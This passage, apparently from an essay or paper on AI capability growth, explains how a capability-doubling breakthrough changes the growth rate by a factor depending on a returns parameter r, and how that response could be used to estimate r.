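A breakthrough is harder to anticipate. If a new training method raised r from 0.8 to 1.2 overnight, earlier growth data would contain no trace of the change. But breakthroughs that leave r unchanged could help to measure r. In the standard model, a discovery that suddenly doubles capability changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^(r − 1). The growth rate falls by 29% if r is 0.5 and by 7% if r is 0.9, and it rises by 15% if r is 1.2. The size of the response depends on r even though the recovery time does not. To estimate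 r this way, a company would have to know how much the discovery raised capability and keep its other inputs steady for long enough to see the change in growth.
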